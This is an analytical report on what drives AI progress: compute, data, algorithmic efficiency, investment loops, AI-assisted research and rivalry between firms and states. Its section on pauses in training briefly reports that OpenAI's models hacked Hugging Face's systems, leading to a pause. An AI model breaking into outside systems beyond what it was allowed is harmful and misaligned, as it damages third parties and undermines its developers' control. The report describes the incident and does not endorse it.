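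Respondents were right to expect a lot from new methods such as reasoning training, but reasoning training also needs more compute. A new algorithm can make compute more valuable by letting developers get better results from extra chips, and the survey gave respondents no way to say so. In such cases, "better algorithms" and "more compute" are both correct answers.

Gelles and colleagues report that an older survey, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), asked experts how unlimited compute would affect AI progress, and that most predicted an increase of 50% or more. This suggests that compute was limiting progress at the time. But the survey didn't ask the same question about data or talent, so it can't show which input limited progress most. It also asked about having more of an input, whereas AI Impacts asked about having less, and the two questions can have different answers. A lab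 whose chips sit idle for lack of good data would gain little from more chips, but it could still lose a lot if it had far fewer.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about what would contribute most to machine intelligence at roughly the human level. According to Gelles and colleagues, some algorithmic approaches ranked highest, followed by computing hardware and then data. In 2022, CSET's respondents looked back on almost exactly the decade that followed and gave compute the most credit and algorithms the least. They predicted that algorithms would matter most over the next decade.

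The comparison is loose because the two surveys reached different people, and Müller and Bostrom asked about a goal that might have been many decades away. It is still a reason for caution about the latest prediction that algorithms will overtake compute. Researchers work on finding better methods, so they know which ideas are missing, but they may take the steady growth of computing power for granted until they look back.

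## What measured trends say about compute, data and algorithms

Researchers in the AI Impacts and CSET surveys gave computing power the most credit for AI's past progress. Analysts can test that view by counting chips, estimating how much computation each published model required and tracking benchmark scores over time. They can't directly observe the contribution of better algorithms, so they infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

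### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. The rate for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the rate for datasets comes from Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 | November 2026 |
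| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | Recent years | November 2026 |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5-fold | Recent years | February 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | November 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 | November 2026 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold (doubling every 7 months) | Since August 2024 | June 2026 |

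Even for training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Multiplying the growth rates for cost and chip performance (3.5 × 1.49) gives about 5.2, close to the rate for training compute. On a log scale, higher spending supplied roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute and cheaper computing supplied a quarter. The AI Impacts respondents had instead ranked the falling cost of computing first and funding well behind. They were judging an earlier decade, but the survey's own figure for that decade, a 20-fold fall in price, means computing per dollar grew only about 35% a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, cheaper hardware accounted for about a fifth of that growth. Developers got more compute mostly by spending more, although cheaper chips may have attracted some of that money.

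Compute and data also overlap, so an analyst who ranks them as separate drivers counts much of the same growth twice. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. If compute grows fivefold a year and datasets grow 2.5-fold, models only double in size, and more than half of the growth in compute goes to processing the extra data.

Epoch AI gives no growth rate for electricity use, but it reports that the largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Companies can build one in about two years. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, an earlier record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had less than half that capacity with 1.1 gigawatts of power. Computing capacity can therefore grow much faster than electricity use.

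Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of new chips, which developers can sustain only for a while. They have done it partly by training models for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. But a developer that starts a very long run is stuck with its original methods, and a rival that starts later with better ones may finish first. Epoch AI thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster.

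Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% within about three years.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match newer models, because no one in 2012 trained a language model with a budget as large as those of 2023.

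Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to the scaling law:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^b) × e^(−qt)

Here t is a model's publication date in years, and p and q describe how quickly better methods reduce the error for a given model size N and amount of data D. They fitted the formula to about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using each model's error at predicting text from Wikipedia and an older collection of news text. After testing around 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

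This method's main weakness is that newer models usually had both better algorithms and more compute, so the data contain few cases where only one changed. The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay in Epoch AI's newsletter by one of the 2024 paper's researchers, accepts a critic's argument that this assumption could have made the estimate as much as nine times too fast.

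For a newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put many models on a single scale of capability. They then used the equation

C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, each with four models, so k rests on 12 models. Once they had k, they could attribute the rest of the frontier's improvement to b.

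Their central estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. The table gives their results for each family, and an added column shows how much a fivefold increase in compute would raise capability.

| Model family used to find k | k | Yearly gain from fivefold compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
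| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

With LLaMA 2, compute contributes more than better methods, but with LLaMA 3.1, methods contribute twice as much as compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the second result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a 16-fold gain in efficiency a year, and an average using his own weights implies about 60-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval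 of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catch-up is faster partly because, when a model is distilled, analysts usually don't count the compute that trained its teacher model. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Scher's figures also include some gains from post-training, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out.

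His method can also give absurd results because each line passes through only a few models. One of his capability levels implied a 30,000-fold gain a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that agree much more closely, with halving times of six to eight months, though they measure different things. One is the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of open models. The newsletter essay's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

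### Dividing the credit

To divide the growth of effective compute between training compute and efficiency, analysts can take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

compute's share = ln(growth in compute) / [ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)]

If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice. A 2.8-fold gain in efficiency adds about 1.5 doublings, so compute accounts for 2 of the 3.5 doublings, or 57%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines the same growth in compute with a sixfold gain in efficiency, equal to 2.6 doublings, which reduces compute's share to 44%.

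| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share if compute grows 4-fold | Compute's share if compute grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 57% | 61% |
| 6-fold | 44% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 41% |

Compute ranks first only if it grows faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. The two would tie if efficiency improved fourfold or fivefold a year, which is well inside the range of every major estimate, so the ranking depends on a rate that nobody has measured well. Using the catch-up rates would reduce compute's share to a third or less, but they don't belong in this formula because a company that copies a stronger model doesn't advance the frontier.

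Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson give compute a much larger share in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores in a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry raised effective compute 7.5-fold, while the compute used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

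The 5,000-fold increase makes this result less convincing. It is measured from Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released 19 months later. At fivefold annual growth, compute would have increased only about 13-fold in that time. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the data for the early period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better model, four months earlier. If compute had grown 13-fold and efficiency had still improved 7.5-fold, compute's share would be about 56%.

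The results for smaller models are harder to dispute. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the test fell 50-fold. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th, even after adjusting for release date. Algorithms therefore matter a great deal for reaching a given quality with less compute, even if compute matters more for building the best model.

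### Why the split may be artificial

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without some of the main innovations since 2012.

Most innovations saved little compute, and each change to the details of the transformer reduced the amount required by less than half. Combined with the switch to the transformer itself, these changes made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate effects would have predicted.

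The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an older design for language models, grew with compute, from about eightfold to 29-fold within the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate that the advantage reached 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, worked out in 2022, also helped more at larger scales. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach's team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

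This undermines the division into shares. After developers adopted the transformer, its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing only because they trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same modern transformer design gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a standard transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

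Neither compute nor algorithms alone explains such gains. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would have been only a modest improvement without that compute. If compute stopped growing, much of what analysts have recorded as algorithmic progress might stop as well.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but the experiments were small. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate across several orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or post-training. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better data may explain most of the gains called algorithmic, because developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic material chosen for the tasks they care about. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate better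 data from better algorithms, so the gains these studies attribute to algorithms are partly gains from data.

Finding new methods may also require compute. If an innovation helps mainly at large scale, researchers can't recognise its value in a small experiment. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that many innovations took little compute to develop. He estimated that half of the 36 he listed from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would have been possible if researchers had never had more than eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that did use significant resources, though, the compute required doubled each year.

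Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That may be too optimistic, because half of the innovations don't necessarily produce half of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the gains. Researchers with only a few chips could develop many useful refinements and still miss the next change as important as the transformer.

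### Two measures of the result

Analysts also need to measure what AI can do, so they can see whether faster growth in the inputs brings faster progress. A single benchmark is a poor measure because models often reach the top score within a year or two.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

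score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With s = 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 88%. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because different benchmarks have some models in common, the method can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

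A single index hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers can train models specifically to do well on them.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It is usually given for a 50% success rate. Tadepalli puts its doubling time at four to seven months. The Government Office for Science reports a faster increase, from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is about one doubling every three months.

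A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can leave a model alone for 12 hours. The tasks also cover a narrow part of the economy.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. They extrapolated the capability trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Both measures can show when the pace of improvement changed, but not which input caused an improvement.

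### What reinforcement learning and inference compute changed

The pace changed in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

The timing of the acceleration is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. But their method isn't very reliable, because it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that didn't contain one. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration.

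Growth in training compute slowed over roughly the same period. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased it about 100-fold with each full generation. In 2026, the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The fivefold annual rate is an average since 2020, so it doesn't show this slowdown.

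The Transformer news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause in pretraining bigger models. Even the richest companies needed time to build larger data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

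Capability accelerated while training runs grew more slowly, but this is not strong evidence for algorithms over compute, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute. An analyst who counts only pretraining compute will therefore credit algorithms with gains that came partly from these other uses of compute. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

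Inference compute also makes efficiency harder to define. A reasoning model can match a larger model that used far more training compute. But it may need many more calculations for each answer, so whether it is more efficient depends on how often people use it.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. But Epoch AI had found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Chips that serve customers aren't available for training, so a successful product can delay the next model unless its revenue pays for more chips.

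### How far scaling can go by 2030

Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training runs could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by 2030, which still looks achievable, though only just. Public estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so such a run would need 2 × 10²⁹. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4, which leaves a factor of 400. If training compute grew fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that level in early 2029.

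Data centres provide a better check, because developers can own the chips for a larger run without having started one. If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40% of that in training, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days, or do one ten times as large in 100 days. A lack of chips or power therefore no longer explains why nobody has announced a much larger run. Epoch AI expects training compute to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps only briefly.

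A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days would need almost 40 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the capacity of the largest site continues to double every seven months, one site will be big enough around the end of 2029. That trend implies a site with the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by January 2028, but Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by then. If no company builds anything larger by that date and growth continues at the slower pace, no single site will be big enough until about 2031. Developers could still reach the target earlier by linking several sites or training for longer.

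Electricity could also hold developers back. Epoch AI estimates that today's largest data centres use close to a gigawatt. With today's chips, 40 times the capacity of Colossus 2 would therefore need nearly 40 gigawatts, roughly what 40 million American homes use. More efficient chips or spreading the run over more than 100 days would reduce that figure.

Estimates of the stock of text differ widely but imply similar dates for running out. Bengio and colleagues put high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10 trillion tokens. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about 300 trillion, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. If datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, a stock 30 times as large would last less than four years longer.

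Synthetic data can ease the shortage of training data, but it requires more compute and helps mainly where a computer can check the answers. A data shortage may therefore slow progress in some skills long before others.

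## Investment, adoption and AI-assisted research as drivers

Shortages of data and electricity may limit AI by 2030, but developers will reach those limits only if someone keeps paying for larger training runs. Foresight studies describe two feedback loops that could sustain progress. In the investment loop, people's use of AI helps pay for better models. In the research loop, AI systems speed up the development of later systems.

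### How adoption pays for better models

The investment loop has five steps:

1. People and companies use an AI product, and some of them pay for it.
2. This revenue, or the prospect of more, persuades companies and investors to put up money.
3. Developers spend the money on chips, data centres and staff.
4. They train better models or find cheaper ways to run existing ones.
5. Better or cheaper models attract more use, and the loop starts again.

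Suppose each extra dollar of revenue brings in a further g dollars after one pass through the loop. If g stays below 1, an extra $1 billion eventually grows to $1/(1 − g) billion, which is $2 billion if g is 0.5 and $5 billion if g is 0.8. If g were above 1, revenue would keep growing until chips, customers or something else ran out.

Nobody seems to have measured g, but it's fairly clear that it would fall if training costs rose without making the models much more useful, if investors demanded higher returns, or if competition forced developers to pass the gains on to customers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* cites an OpenAI employee's claim that the price of AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. After a fall that large, customers would have to buy a hundred times as much for revenue to stay the same.

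Investors can also fund AI development before there are customers, so expected revenue can keep the loop going for years, as long as investors still believe the revenue will come.

### What the largest companies spend

Four American companies do much of the spending. In an independent blog post, *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI.

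The annual plans below come from Fitzgerald. The quarterly figures come mainly from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure.

| Company | Planned for 2026 | Third-quarter spending | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
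| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science was somewhat reassured that technology companies often paid for their investments out of retained earnings. This is becoming less true. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies spent $257 billion of the $402 billion in cash their operations generated. In the same months of 2026, they spent $497 billion of $498 billion, according to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

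The companies now rely more on outside investors. Alphabet plans to issue $85 billion of shares and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could have capital expenditure of $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

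Investors have become more doubtful about this spending. After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value, although three of them reported rapid growth in their cloud businesses. Lower share prices don't stop a company from building data centres, but they make it more expensive to fund them by issuing shares. If this continued, the investment loop would weaken even if AI use kept growing.

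### Whether spending follows present or expected use

Some of the spending clearly meets existing demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Business Standard reports that Google cannot meet all the demand for its data centres. Microsoft recently cut its spending plan by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Revenue at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has grown faster still. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. These figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, so they are more reliable than a leak, though quarterly results are normally unaudited. OpenAI's figures are less certain.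 The newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, with very large losses.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also fallen relative to its revenue, from about $2 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 cents in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that total spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion between those periods.

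In the third quarter, however, Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. It blamed this mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. A company that pays that premium probably needs the capacity now, for customers or research.

The cloud companies' revenue is weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of their revenue may be money they invested.

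Longer commitments depend much more on expected use. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Earning that much revenue would take 13 years at the third quarter's rate. It would take about two years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, and nearly five if it grew by 10% a quarter. Growth had been 144% in the second quarter, so the rate can change very quickly.

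Anthropic also sought money from investors, offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70–78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (17 November 2026). Selling them all would raise $56–63 billion before fees, and the buyers would be paying mainly for profits that Anthropic has yet to earn.

Companies buy short-term capacity to meet present demand, but they sign long contracts and build data centres because they expect demand to grow far larger. If they come to expect less growth, investment could fall well before use does, and a study that tracks only current users would miss the change.

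### Whether more capable AI gets more use

The Government Office for Science generally assumes in its scenarios that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It accepts that restricted access, the law, culture or the way organisations work could break this link.

The scenario team's own adoption scores depend heavily on things other than AI capability. Open Frontier scores about two points higher than Slow Burn, although AI is equally capable in both. Take-Off scores only about one point higher than Open Frontier, although AI is far more capable in Take-Off.

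Evidence from companies supports the assumption that adoption tends to rise as AI improves. British firms' use of AI has more than doubled since late 2023, while AI has become much more capable. But the Government Office for Science reports that only about one in four firms used it in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Prices also fell during this period, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone.

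A count of firms that use AI also doesn't show how much they use it. In twelve months, the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000. Heavy use by a small share of firms can bring in a lot of revenue, so paid use matters more to the investment loop than the percentage of firms that have tried a chatbot.

Developers sometimes restrict access to their most capable systems. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Rike and Buchanan report that other companies, including United Airlines and eBay, are moving to block AI agents.

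In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, customers respond to how good a model is relative to its rivals, so a better model can bring its developer a lot of revenue while adding much less to the industry's total.

### How AI speeds up AI research

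In the research loop, developers use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results. This lets them test more ideas and find better training methods sooner. The next model is better at research, so it speeds up the work further.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months and makes researchers f times as fast, but the next doubling needs d times as much work. It will take 12 × d/f months:

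- If f is 1.3 and d is 1.5, the next doubling takes about 14 months, and progress slows even though AI is helping.
- If f is 1.5 and d is 1.3, it takes about 10 months, and progress accelerates.

The ratio d/f plays the same role as r in the OECD's extrapolation. This loop weakens when the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. It also weakens if researchers can't get enough chips for their experiments, so it partly depends on the investment loop.

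### What the coding trials found

AI's most obvious effect on AI research has been in programming, but even there trials conflict. The Government Office for Science cites studies that found productivity gains of up to 56% for certain tasks. One study it cites, by Cui and colleagues (2024), found that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. But in METR's 2025 trial, described earlier, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI.

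Completing 26% more tasks in the same time means spending about 21% less time on each, if the tasks are equally difficult. So one group saved about a fifth of its time and the other lost about a fifth. Both results could be right, since an assistant may be less useful to people who know their code very well and are working on a complex problem.

The trials also can't settle whether AI speeds up research now, because they tested assistants that predate the long-running agents of 2026. Neither trial measured how much faster AI itself improved.

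### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic published newer figures in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Three of the levels matter here:

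- **AL3:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4:** AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is what Anthropic means by "leads".
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution on its own. Anthropic reports no work at this level.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

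The rise in the share of tasks led by AI doesn't show how much faster research is advancing. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, none of them led by AI. It then has AI lead 35 extra tasks that nobody would have bothered to do before. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, although the staff do the same work as before. If the extra tasks are minor, research has hardly sped up. Anthropic also assessed its own work from internal records, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

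Even large savings on some tasks may have a modest effect overall. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the total gain when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would be 1.8 times as fast. These are illustrations, because Anthropic's percentages may not correspond to shares of time.

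The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. Anthropic could have AI do more of the reviewing, but the next slowest step would then limit progress.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its research, which is consistent with this arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. AI-assisted research therefore already seems to be driving AI development, adding to the effects of compute and human researchers rather than replacing them.

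That could change quickly, since the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in about six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because energy or chips run short. In the second, AI makes research much more efficient while people still set its direction. In the third, AI fully takes over its own improvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path and thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. This is only weak evidence against a stall, because growth that later levels off can look exponential at first.

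### Rivalry between companies and states

Competition gives companies a reason to spend even when they doubt the returns. In March 2026, the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in a ranking based on users' votes, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Under the ranking's chess-style scoring, this means people would prefer the top model to the fourth in only about 53% of comparisons.

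With such small differences, a developer that stops improving its models can quickly lose customers. The lead changed again in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that automating AI research is the company's core business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On that reading, rivalry strengthens both loops, because companies compete to buy chips and to automate their research.

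Price competition weakens the investment loop by leaving developers less money for the next model, unless lower prices increase use enough to make up the difference. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

Governments compete as well. The Centre for Future Generations reports that after large American investment plans in early 2025, China announced a programme worth one trillion yuan (about $138 billion) and the EU announced plans for more than €200 billion. These sums may overstate what governments will spend, since private investors were supposed to provide €150 billion of the European money. Rivalry between states can also slow progress. American export controls ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although LaC News24 reports that Chinese companies can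 still use them remotely.

### Pauses in training

Safety concerns began to work against rapid AI development in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged a slower pace but argued that companies could manage this themselves. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

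Competitive pressure continued after Amodei's appeal. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down on its own. Anthropic had already called in June for a global mechanism to slow or pause development, with a way to verify compliance. Without such a mechanism, a company that pauses has to trust its rivals to do the same or accept that it may fall behind.

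Short pauses have little direct effect on compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that falls two weeks behind has about 6% less than it would have had. A year's delay would leave it with a fifth as much. Even then, companies could keep building data centres during the pause and catch up afterwards.

A pause in training doesn't necessarily interrupt the investment loop either. Developers can use the idle chips to run existing models for paying customers, which is valuable when they are short of capacity. But if the pause lasts long enough for customers to move to a rival, or for investors to expect less growth, developers will find it harder to pay for the next round of chips.

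## How the choice of method changes the ranking

Researchers who agree about the facts of AI development can still rank its drivers differently. Which experts they choose, how they word the questions and how they combine the answers can each change which driver comes first.

### Different ways to add up the same opinions

Suppose seven experts rank three drivers of AI progress:

| Number of experts | First | Second | Third |
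|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Compute | Algorithms | Data |
| 2 | Data | Algorithms | Compute |
| 2 | Algorithms | Data | Compute |

If the organisers count first choices, compute wins with 3, against 2 each for data and algorithms. If they score the same rankings by giving two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, algorithms win with 9 points, against 6 each for compute and data.

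The two rules disagree because the panel is split on compute. Three experts put it first and four put it last, so it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other two drivers by 4 to 3. Everyone puts algorithms first or second. A points system therefore suits organisers who want a driver that the whole panel takes seriously, though it would demote compute even if its three supporters were right.

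Data can also win if the organisers eliminate the driver with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes to the second choices of the experts who chose it. Data and algorithms tie for the fewest. If the organisers draw lots and eliminate algorithms, data beats compute by 4 to 3.

The list of options also affects the ranking. If the organisers split compute into "chips" and "electricity", and one of the three compute supporters prefers electricity, chips get only two first choices and compute's lead disappears.

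In the first round of their European study, Ojanen and colleagues added up each issue's ranks. Some panellists found ranking difficult because they considered many of the options equally important, so the team used only ratings in the second round. An expert who thinks compute and data matter equally still has to rank one above the other, and enough such arbitrary choices could produce an overall order that nobody on the panel believes in.

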